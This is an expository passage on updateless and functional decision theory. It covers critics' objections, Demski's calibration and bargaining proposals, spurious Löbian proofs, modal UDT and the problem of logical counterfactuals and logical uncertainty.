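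MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of its situation and of what each action will yield should choose the action that yields the most. Abram Demski, one of UDT's main defenders, replied beneath MacAskill's post that taking Left is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks any statement of a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. An agent disposed to take Left almost always finds the box empty, and Demski counts those cases in favour of taking Left, but MacAskill sees no reason for an agent looking at a bomb to care about them.

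MacAskill also doubts that the prior is a sensible standard even in ordinary life. Suppose someone's prior favoured avocado sandwiches over hummus, but after tasting both she prefers hummus. He claims that choosing by the prior means eating avocado. This objection fails, because a policy can depend on what she learns. If her prior gives avocado a 60% chance of being the better sandwich, and only the better one is worth anything, she does best by planning to eat whichever she prefers after tasting both. By that prior, this policy is right every time, while always eating avocado is right 60% of the time.

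Both sides also appeal to results, but they measure them differently. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better over a lifetime, but he thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

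In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. An FDT agent has children, because if FDT recommended against it, he would probably never have been born. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives a better life. FDT's defenders reply that the comparison should assume father and son follow the same theory. If both followed CDT, the father would have had no children, so the son would not exist to enjoy the better life.

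### Objections to logical dependence

Both critics also attack the idea that an agent's choice determines the output of a computation wherever it runs. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent would presumably treat the link between her prediction and its choice as only a correlation and take both boxes, even though her forecasts are better than chance. He also imagines gradually changing a simple physical process until it becomes a sophisticated predictor. At some point FDT would have to switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could cause that switch.

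He also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same one if it means "positive" in that country. Schwarz also worries that asking what would happen if FDT gave a different output means supposing something mathematically false, from which anything follows by the usual rules of mathematics.

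These problems are serious for FDT, and for UDT wherever it relies on logical dependence. As Demski notes in his reply to MacAskill, they don't count against acting on the prior itself, because a single player with a fully specified game tree needs no logical counterfactuals.

### Judging policies and judging acts

MacAskill suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. CDT and EDT are standards of rightness for individual acts, while much of the case for FDT concerns how well agents do if they follow it. A standard of rightness can differ from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, for example, checkmate is the standard for winning, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. If the question is which procedure an agent should run, MacAskill thinks the answer will be a messy set of shortcuts that depends on the environment,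 because no brain could do the calculations that any of these theories require.

His alternative, Global CDT, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own causal consequences. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Being a cooperator has better consequences if the agent will face many such dilemmas, or if others can tell what sort of person it is. On this view, the argument for UDT rests on confusing reasons for acquiring a disposition with reasons for acting on it.

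However, global CDT can't match all of UDT's recommendations. Once the coin has landed tails and Omega has made its prediction, the only further effect of a disposition to pay is the loss of $100. Global CDT then favours getting rid of the disposition, even though it may have favoured acquiring it earlier.

Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, the sentences are the same as before, except that a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses serves 10 years. A prisoner who cares about her partner's sentence as much as her own adds the two together. If her partner stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her partner confesses, the total is 10 either way. She can therefore stay silent without departing from CDT. A proud blackmail victim who would rather be ruined than give in doesn't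 need to bind himself either. Changing what the agent wants doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where the agent wants only money, but Schwarz says that such situations practically never arise.

### Transparent boxes and the predictor's rule

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the best policy depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. She might forecast what the agent would do if it saw the large box full, what it would do if it saw the box empty, or both. The table assumes a perfect predictor, $1,000 in the small box, and $1,000,000 in the large box if she fills it. "One" means taking only the large box and "two" means taking both.

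| Policy | She fills it if the agent would take one on seeing it full | She fills it if the agent would take one on seeing it empty | She fills it only if the agent would take one in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One if full, one if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One if full, two if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Two if full, two if empty | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

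If the predictor forecasts the response to a full box, as in the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, a UDT agent takes only the large box when it sees the million. The agent's choice on seeing an empty box makes no difference if the predictor never errs. If she sometimes errs, the agent should take both boxes when the large one is empty. If she forecasts only the response to an *empty* box, the best policy is to take only the large box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. An agent with this policy finds the large box full, because it would have left the $1,000 had that box been empty, and it collects the contents of both. CDT and EDT agents always take both boxes and receive $1,000 under either rule.

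Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, uses this problem to defend UDT. His predictor, Omega, forecasts how the agent would respond to a full box, but he then explains why a UDT agent would leave the small box even when the large one is empty. A reader objected that under this rule an agent facing an empty large box should take both, and the table supports the objection, since taking one box there never gains anything. Demski remarks in a footnote that variations in the rule don't matter much on most theories he knows of, but they clearly matter for UDT. The slip doesn't affect his main argument, because an agent that sees a full box should still take only that box.

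### Decision problems as functions of a procedure

Demski rejects the compromise that UDT is about policies and CDT is about acts, because he thinks it depends on an inadequate notion of a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe what he calls a decision-point, which is an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at one moment. A decision procedure is a function that assigns an action to every decision-point. Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole procedure as input and produces a world and a utility, possibly with randomness. The result can depend on what the procedure outputs at several decision-points, as when Omega asks what an agent would do on seeing a full box. It cannot depend on the procedure's source code, which rules out problems where an agent is punished simply for following FDT.

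This definition lets one ask whether an agent could actually end up in the situation described. Demski's condition, observation calibration, requires the agent's beliefs to match what really happens when its procedure is put into the problem. If x is the agent's observation, then for every event e,

the agent's probability of e = P(e | x),

where P gives the true probabilities of the worlds that result from running that procedure. The condition doesn't apply to observations that have zero probability under P. A parallel condition covers the agent's estimates of utility.

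Transparent Newcomb passes this test whatever procedure the agent uses. Suppose the agent's procedure is to take both boxes when it sees that the large one is full. Omega consults the procedure and leaves the large box empty. The agent then sees an empty box and correctly believes that it is empty. It never really sees a full box, so calibration doesn't constrain what it would believe if it did.

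The tobacco case, usually known as the smoking lesion, fails the test. On the figures used earlier, an agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it doesn't. Suppose half the population smokes, which makes the overall rate 0.5. CDT agents all smoke, with or without the gene. If the gene is as common among them as among everyone else, half of them will get cancer, not 80%. The problem's statistics are therefore false of the agents it is supposed to evaluate, and they would be equally false of a group of EDT agents who all abstained.

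Correcting the statistics removes the usual disagreement between CDT and EDT. Demski suggests giving an EDT agent a "trembling hand", a tiny chance of taking each action at random, so that it can evaluate actions it would otherwise never take. He relied on a similar assumption in an earlier post, *CDT=EDT=UDT*. These random actions are independent of the gene, so the chance of cancer is 0.5 whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and abstaining 0.5 × (−10) = −5, so an EDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does.

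This resembles the older "tickle defence" of EDT. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, an agent that notices the desire already has any evidence about the gene that its action could provide. Critics used models of deliberation to argue that introspection does not always remove the correlation between the action and the gene. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that adequately rational deliberation does remove it, although he describes his proposal as modest. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but thought that a decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Demski replies that someone designing an agent would not deliberately limit its self-knowledge, and that agents can learn about their own behaviour over time. He admits that real agents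 can be deeply mistaken, and that calibration is not always a realistic assumption.

He also describes a rival condition, subjective-state calibration, which is more favourable to updating. It requires an agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever the problem depends on its choice, including inside Omega's hypothetical. An agent that seems to see a full box must then allow for the possibility that Omega is only imagining it. As with the simulated copy in counterfactual mugging, a small suspicion (here, anything above 0.1%) gives it a causal reason to leave the small box. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow a wider range of problems, though he can imagine concluding that the two are equally general.

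If one accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average performance, UDT is optimal in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. This gives MacAskill little reason to change his mind, because he never agreed to judge an act by the average performance of the procedure behind it. Demski also argues from what an agent is. An animal's organs and behaviours mostly serve shared purposes, and he thinks good advice should not set an agent's decisions against one another. This supports the claim that a good reasoner does not need to bind itself, but someone who doesn't expect rational choices to cohere over time can still reject it.

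Demski also concedes that a UDT agent needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't supply. CDT and EDT agents need only the information given at a decision-point, which for CDT includes causal information. Consider two coins, one that lands heads half the time and one that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. After either lands tails, the agent's probability of heads is zero, so that probability doesn't show which coin Omega used. But judged by the prior, paying Omega is worth $4,950 with the fair coin and about −$90 with the biased one. UDT therefore gives an optimal procedure for each calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them. One possible remedy is to include the prior in the information at each decision-point. What the prior should contain, including which mathematical facts, remains open.

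### Bargaining between possible worlds

A fixed prior can also make an agent disregard strong evidence about what it should value. *Geometric UDT*, an essay of November 2025, gives the example of an AI that will learn, within seconds of being switched on, whether people value rainbows or puppies. Its prior probability for each is 1/2. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The best policy is to make whichever people turn out to value, which is worth 95 on average. In this case a UDT agent follows that policy, as an agent that updates would.

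A problem arises if people's values extend to worlds other than their own. Puppy-lovers might care about puppies in the rainbow-lovers' world as much as in their own, and rainbow-lovers might feel the same about rainbows. The essay calls such hypotheses about what people value "nosy neighbours". Always making rainbows now averages 1/2 × (100 + 100) = 100, while making what people value in each world still averages 95. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people love puppies.

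Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they fail to agree, the agent follows the policy f0 that it would follow if it updated. The agent looks for a policy f that is better than f0 for every hypothesis, and chooses the one with the largest product of gains. With two hypotheses the product is

[E(U | f, H1) − E(U | f0, H1)] × [E(U | f, H2) − E(U | f0, H2)],

where E(U | f, H1) is the expected utility of following f if H1 is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* lays out the bargaining procedure, in which each party first discards any outcome that leaves it worse off than having no agreement. Without this step, two losses could multiply to give a large positive number.

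In the example above, no policy benefits both sides, so the agent keeps f0 and makes what people value. With different yields, a trade can arise. Suppose rainbows are worth 100 in the rainbow-lovers' world and 120 in the puppy-lovers' world, while puppies are worth 90 in the first and 60 in the second.

| Policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Average by the prior | Product of gains |
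|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value in each world (f0) | 100 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 220 | 0 | 110 | discarded |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 150 | 75 | discarded |
| Make the other thing in each world | 120 | 90 | 105 | 20 × 30 = 600 |

Of these four policies, an agent that updates follows f0, and an ordinary UDT agent always makes rainbows. Geometric UDT favours making puppies for rainbow-lovers and rainbows for puppy-lovers, since each side gains from what happens in the other's world. An ordinary UDT agent would also choose this policy if it assigned the rainbow hypothesis a prior probability of, say, 45%. *Geometric UDT* calls a prior that justifies the bargain in this way "fair", as opposed to the agent's "honest" prior, here 50%.

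In a discussion below the essay, one reader argued that rainbows are the right answer in the original case. If it makes no difference under either hypothesis which world the agent is in, the agent might as well make whichever takes fewer resources. The essay's author agreed that this is right if the 50% figures describe what people want. But if they describe uncertainty about people's unknown true values, he prefers a guarantee that the agent won't sacrifice those values entirely. A defender of expected utility can fairly reply that the guarantee lowers the expected value calculated from the agent's honest prior.

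The proposal also fails when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, because no policy can benefit both. The product of gains is then zero for every remaining policy, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. According to *Geometric UDT*, this is likely to be common in systems that learn from very broad sets of hypotheses. One possible remedy is to require agreement only from a coalition that very likely includes people's actual values.

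In *Coherent Care*, Demski applies the same idea to counterfactual mugging. If the agent treats the result of the toss as bearing on what it ultimately cares about, it evaluates heads and tails separately. Paying gains $10,000 under heads but loses $100 under tails, and that loss is enough for the agent to refuse. If the agent instead treats both results as parts of a single hypothesis, it pays. Full updating is then one extreme, where every fact bears on what the agent cares about, and ordinary UDT is the other. Demski says he has not completely worked out this picture. In particular, it needs a principle for deciding which facts should divide the evaluation in this way, since this determines whether the agent pays.

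### Keeping faith with one's past self

Another way to reconcile the two sides is to read UDT as an account of commitment rather than a theory of rational choice. On this reading, an agent commits once, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It then pays Omega and refuses blackmailers out of loyalty to its past self. It need not believe that it can change the past, or that worlds it knows to be unreal still matter. It can even agree with Schwarz that paying, considered as a single act, is irrational.

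This changes the argument from dynamic inconsistency, because the agent has bound itself through its own resolve and so no longer follows the best policy "even when nothing binds it". A reader of *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* pointed out that some thought experiments stipulate that a CDT agent has no psychological means of binding itself this way. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing on related grounds in *The philosopher's paradox*. They argue that a rational person's mental states cohere over time, and compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has left the club.

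Whether people could keep such a commitment while looking at MacAskill's bomb is a psychological question. A commitment made today also can't influence predictions that someone made yesterday based on the agent's character. Supporters answer that hardly any predictor has studied people closely enough for this to matter, but that answer doesn't apply to a program whose source code others already have. An agent that promises to do what it would have been good to commit to must also work out what that is, which requires a prior and a way to calculate what would follow from each policy.

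## Why the rule is not yet an algorithm

Someone who accepts UDT still can't program it. Dai's formulation relies on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out what would follow from each policy, and nobody has written that subroutine in full. More computing power would not be enough to solve the problem, because it appears even when the agent knows everything about its situation and has nothing to observe, so that a policy is simply an output.

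Let A be a deterministic program without input, and let U be a world program, which runs A and returns a utility. A can read the source code of both, and A() stands for the output of A. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill:

if A() = 5, then U() = 5

if A() = 10, then U() = 10.

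The agent should take the $10. To reach that conclusion by comparing its options, it has to consider what would happen if it took the $5. But A has only one output. If that output is 10, "A() = 5" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5". A statement about what would be true if a computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual, and the usual ways of interpreting "if" don't make sense of it.

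### Why the ordinary meanings of "if" fail

Standard Bayesian theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that fits the theory and knows its own source code therefore knows its own action. If it takes the $10, its probability of taking the $5 is zero, and

P(U() = 5 | A() = 5) = P(U() = 5 and A() = 5) / P(A() = 5) = 0/0.

Real agents don't know every logical truth, but they can still learn what they are going to do.

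Keeping the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, since its hardware could always fail, makes the division work, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that the result can be misleading. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, worth 5, although the right path is worth 10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would lead to other mistakes that lose it, say, 100. Conditional on going right, the agent expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left, even though it would get 10 by going right with working circuits.

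Another remedy is to make the agent take each action at random now and then. Computer scientists call this epsilon-exploration, and the "trembling hand" that Demski gives EDT agents is similar. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. In repeated games, exploration often gives the agent realistic expectations. But the agent learns from it what happens when it acts *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would look untrustworthy from the start.

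Logical implication avoids the division by zero, but it makes every "if P, then Q" true when P is false. If the agent takes the $10, "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is true, but so is "if A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000". Once the agent can prove that it will not take the $5, it can also prove both statements, because anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). An agent that has not yet proved what it will do may do better, since the source code of U by itself yields only the sensible conditionals.

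### Choosing by proof

Proof-based UDT tries to exploit this. It uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state and prove facts about programs. A program can refer to its own source code by a technique called quining. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the agent has a finite list of policies and a finite list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and chooses as follows:

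1. Starting with the best outcome o, it asks of each policy f whether PA proves "if A() = f, then U() = o".
2. It returns the first policy for which there is such a proof. If no policy has one, it moves on to the next-best outcome.
3. If it runs out of outcomes, it returns the first policy on its list.

In the blackmail case where the researcher predicts the agent from its original source code, the outcomes in millions of dollars are 0 if the researcher never uses the virus, −100 if the agent pays and −150 if it refuses after the release. The algorithm first looks for a proof of "if A() = Pay, then U() = 0". If there were one, the agent would return Pay, the researcher would release the virus, and the outcome would be −100. PA would then have proved a falsehood, so no such proof exists if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The algorithm next looks for a proof that refusing leads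 to 0. PA can prove this because the researcher's prediction depends on the same computation as the agent's choice, so the agent refuses.

The programmer doesn't need to tell the agent where its copies are, because proving anything about U requires finding them. But the search for a proof requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The search runs forever if there is no proof, and no ordinary program can always detect this in advance. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want to define the best choice before asking how to compute it.

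### A proof that makes itself true

Small changes to the search can have large effects. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it unexpectedly proves that taking the $10 would yield $0, so it takes the $5.

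The reason is Löb's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* dates to 1953. Write □R for "PA proves R". One might expect PA to prove "if □R, then R" for every sentence R, since this only expresses confidence in its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

if PA proves (□R → R), then PA proves R.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then R".

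1. If PA proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence "□L → R". It can check its own proof of L as well, so it proves □L, and from the two it proves R. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □L → □R.
2. By assumption PA proves □R → R, so it also proves □L → R.
3. "□L → R" is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
4. PA can check that proof too, which gives it □L, and step 2 then gives it R.

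Let R be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". Suppose PA proves R. With enough time, the agent finds this proof, or another that favours the $5, and takes the $5. U then returns 5, so the first half of R is true. The second half is also true because the agent does not take the $10. PA can carry out this argument from the source code of A and U, so it proves □R → R. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves R. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the $5.

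Every step is valid and R is true in the ordinary logical sense, so further thought would not expose an error. The agent takes the $5 because of the proof, and the proof is correct because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Doubt about the situation often doesn't prevent this, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason the same way about the case where it does.

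They admit that their agent makes the mistake easily, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. An agent that tried shorter proofs first and accepted the first informative one would take the $10, since the natural proof is very short here. But this search order doesn't protect agents in general. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes a world that performs a long calculation before paying out the $10. The natural proof has to include this calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can leave it out because the calculation happens only in a branch that the agent never takes.

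cousin_it, the pseudonym of the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, also constructed an agent that receives its proofs from a separate program. That program looks only for a proof that the inferior action is best and ignores all others. By Löb's theorem it finds one, and the agent acts on it. The agent checks every proof for validity, and every proof it receives is valid, so a mathematical intuition that never makes a mistake can still lead an agent to the wrong action.

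In the discussion, a reader suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that it could never prove what it would do. Slepnev replied that this fails when the world contains several copies of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent normally takes both boxes and the predictor's copy has an independent source of randomness. If the agent takes one box by accident, the copy almost certainly still took both, so one-boxing looks worthless and the agent behaves much like a CDT agent. If the agent and the copy share a source of randomness, the agent gets the right answer, but only because someone has told it which parts of the world are its copies.

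### Taking the action one has proved one will not take

In 2011 Nesov and Slepnev found a repair, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* sets out. They call it playing chicken with the universe. Where S is the formal system in which the agent looks for proofs, the agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some action has none, give up.
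3. Return the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, S can prove from the source code of U that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing yields $42. U can't return both amounts, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. By step 1, the agent would then take one box, and S would have proved a falsehood. This can't happen if S is sound, so the agent can find only the sensible conditionals, and it takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning rules out a proof that taking the $10 bill yields $0.

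Step 1 never operates if S is sound. It is there to stop S from proving that the agent will avoid a given action. Someone reasoning outside S can assume that S is sound and deduce that the agent takes one box, but S can't reproduce this argument because it can't prove its own soundness. The step also needs a halting oracle, because the agent must know that no proof of any length exists. Limiting the length of proofs would make the program computable, but Slepnev objects that nothing in the decision problem determines what the limit should be.

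Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has no separate step for playing chicken, but it has a similar safeguard. The agent always takes the action named in the proof it acts on, so if PA is sound, it receives the outcome named there. A proof that taking the $5 yields $10 would make the agent take the $5 and receive $5, which would contradict the proof. But the agent in the spurious-proof example rejects the $10 because of a conditional about taking the $10. Since it never takes the $10, the conditional is never tested.

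Soares and Fallenstein go further and claim that PA can't prove, of any policy, that the agent will not follow it, a result they credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The claim is slightly too strong. If the agent tries the $10 before the $5, PA can prove that the agent finds the obvious proof at once and takes the $10, and so doesn't take the $5. This exception is harmless because the agent has already found a policy that leads to the best outcome.

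The safeguard no longer works when the algorithm evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program never outputs Medium, so by explosion it also proves that outputting Medium would yield 3. The algorithm may then identify Medium as the best policy available to the program. They think the example raises a more basic question about what counts as an agent, since it is unclear what "would happen" if a rock with "Low" written on it chose High.

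### Modal UDT

Slepnev later restated proof-based UDT in provability logic, a formal language in which □ means "is provable". The result is modal UDT. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial by Benja Fallenstein, explains how to translate a program with a halting oracle into a formula. Let t mean "the agent takes the $10" and w mean "the world pays $10". The agent takes the $10 if PA proves t → w, and otherwise takes the $5. The two programs become

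t ↔ □(t → w)

w ↔ t.

Replacing w by t in the first line gives t ↔ □(t → t). PA proves "if t, then t", so t is true, and the agent takes the $10 even though its default action is to take the $5. In the agent's formula, t appears only inside a □, because the agent can't run the world that contains it and has to reason by proof. The world can run the agent, so t may appear outside a □ in the world's formula. As long as t appears only inside a □ in the agent's formula, a solution that settles what the agent does always exists, and an ordinary computer can find it without an oracle.

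The method comes from work on games between programs. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that can read each other's source code. Suppose that each of two programs cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other does. PA can then prove that if it proves both cooperate, both do. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate, and so they do. Here the self-fulfilling proof is useful. The programs don't need to have the same code, and neither cooperates with an opponent that defects. According to *A primer on provability logic*, an existing program could compute the results of such games quickly enough to verify Barasz and colleagues' examples.

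In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares wrote a similar program for modal UDT. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The program showed that modal UDT takes its default action, which contradicted a proof they had worked out earlier on a whiteboard, and they then found the mistake in that proof. The agent falls back on its default because the proofs it looks for don't exist. PA can't prove that they don't exist, since proving that any statement is unprovable would prove PA's own consistency. Omega therefore finds no proof of one-boxing and leaves the box empty, even if one-boxing is the default.

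Fallenstein proved the main positive result about modal UDT, which concerns fair problems. A problem is fair if PA can prove that any two agents that take the same action receive the same outcome. For every such problem, one can add true axioms to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger system, gets the best outcome that any agent could get. The proof adds the correct table of actions and outcomes as an axiom. It therefore shows that the decision rule uses the right information well, but leaves open how the agent would get that information.

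No single choice of axioms works for every fair problem. For any version of modal UDT, one can construct a problem that rewards only agents whose action differs from the one that version would take in it. The problem is fair because it treats all agents that take the same action alike, but that version of modal UDT necessarily does badly on it. One can construct such a problem for every decision theory that can be expressed in this framework.

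Another example suggests that provable implication is the wrong notion even where it is well behaved. In *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, the agent gets a utility of 5 for action 2. For action 1 it gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves the conditional C, "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", and action 2 otherwise.

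1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including C. The agent then takes action 1 and receives 0, so C is false.
2. If PA is consistent, action 1 pays 10, so C is true. C is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't prove C, and the agent takes action 2 and receives 5.
4. PA can follow this argument, so it proves that the agent would take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent. It therefore proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".

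Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so it is natural to say that action 1 *would* have yielded 10. But PA proves that it yields 0, and this does not result from a spurious search or an arbitrary limit. The example challenges Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that, roughly, short proofs identify the genuine consequences of a false supposition. If the agent could use the consistency of PA as an extra axiom, it would prove C and receive 10, in line with Fallenstein's result.

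### What proof cannot supply

A proof search has only two outcomes, proved and not proved. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a serious limitation when outcomes depend on chance. In the discussion of his spurious proofs, Slepnev replied that proof-based agents can cope with randomness in the world. He is right when the world program specifies the chances. For instance, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent could prove that one-boxing has an *average* payoff of $990,000. But if the result depends on a calculation that would take a century, an agent without an oracle may have good reasons to expect one answer and still be unable to prove anything, and proof search gives it no way to act on those reasons.

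An oracle does not remove this limitation when other agents also search for proofs, because their behaviour may depend on facts that PA can't settle. Knowing what others will do can also be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so they write 9. The agent can simulate the human, so it proves that any number above 1 would leave it with nothing and writes 1.

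There is also no agreed account of which logical counterfactuals are correct. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed rejecting a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to show that its antecedent is false. Slepnev replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this criterion. FDT uses graphs instead of proofs, but someone must first decide how the agent's program affects every other program. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if it were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

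The correct answer to a decision problem usually looks obvious from outside, where someone can replace one agent with another and see what changes, as Demski does when he defines a decision problem as a function of a procedure. The agent can't do this for itself, because it is part of the only world it sees. Demski and Garrabrant grant that there may be no objectively correct counterfactuals. Yet people easily take the $10 over the $5, even if the only way they can explain taking the $5 is to suppose they had gone blind, and nobody has turned whatever they are doing into an algorithm.

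### The specification for a probabilistic replacement

LessWrong describes the agent's probabilities about its own behaviour as an important input to UDT's calculation, and logical uncertainty as an area that still lacks a proper formalization. A probabilistic replacement for proof search would take the source code of A and U and a limit of t steps of calculation, and give every policy f the value

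V(f) = Σ P_t(U() = u | A() = f) × u,

where the sum runs over the possible utilities u. The failures described above translate into five conditions:

1. The calculation finishes within t steps, without an oracle, and P_t(A() = f) is above zero for every f. Only one of the statements "A() = f" is true, so the agent must keep some probability on falsehoods about itself even as it learns more.
2. For each f, the probabilities of the possible utilities add up to 1. A mathematical claim that the agent has neither proved nor refuted can have any probability in between, according to the evidence for it.
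3. Consequences that are plain from the source code of U count in full. In the five-and-ten problem, V(10) = 10 and V(5) = 5, however sure the agent is of which bill it will take.
4. The supposition "A() = f" affects every program that depends on A, and to the right degree. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The values should be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting.
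5. V(f) reflects what happens to an agent that follows f as its normal policy, even if the agent at hand would do f only through a fault or a random lapse. For the applicant who wants to be a security guard, the value of stealing must include the interviewer's reaction to source code that steals.

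## Probabilities for the outputs of computations

This specification requires probabilities for mathematical statements, but standard probability theory gives every such statement a probability of 0 or 1. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has never worked out the digit might reasonably give φ a probability of 10%. But the theory requires P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and φ must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". If φ is false, the same holds for its negation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives this example and traces recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

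Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. Someone who knows a program whose output depends on a digit of pi can work out the output by reasoning alone, whereas if the output depended on a coin toss, they would have to look at the coin. Standard probability theory does not represent the beliefs a person holds before finishing that reasoning.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has computed it is certain to profit by buying tickets that pay $1 if φ is true from anyone who sells them for 10 cents. Some earlier proposals required P(A) ≤ P(B) only after someone had proved that A implies B, but they did not settle what the probabilities should be before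 then.

### The limits of computable probabilities

No algorithm can compute, even to within 1/4, a probability assignment that gives 1 to every theorem of PA, 0 to everything PA refutes, and coherent values to the rest. Suppose P were such an algorithm, and let Q be a program that computes P("Q outputs 1"), then outputs 0 if the answer is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Q always stops, so PA can prove what it outputs, but either output leads to a contradiction. If Q outputs 1, the true probability is 1 and the computed answer is at least 3/4, so Q outputs 0. If Q outputs 0, the true probability is 0 and the computed answer is at most 1/4, so Q outputs 1.

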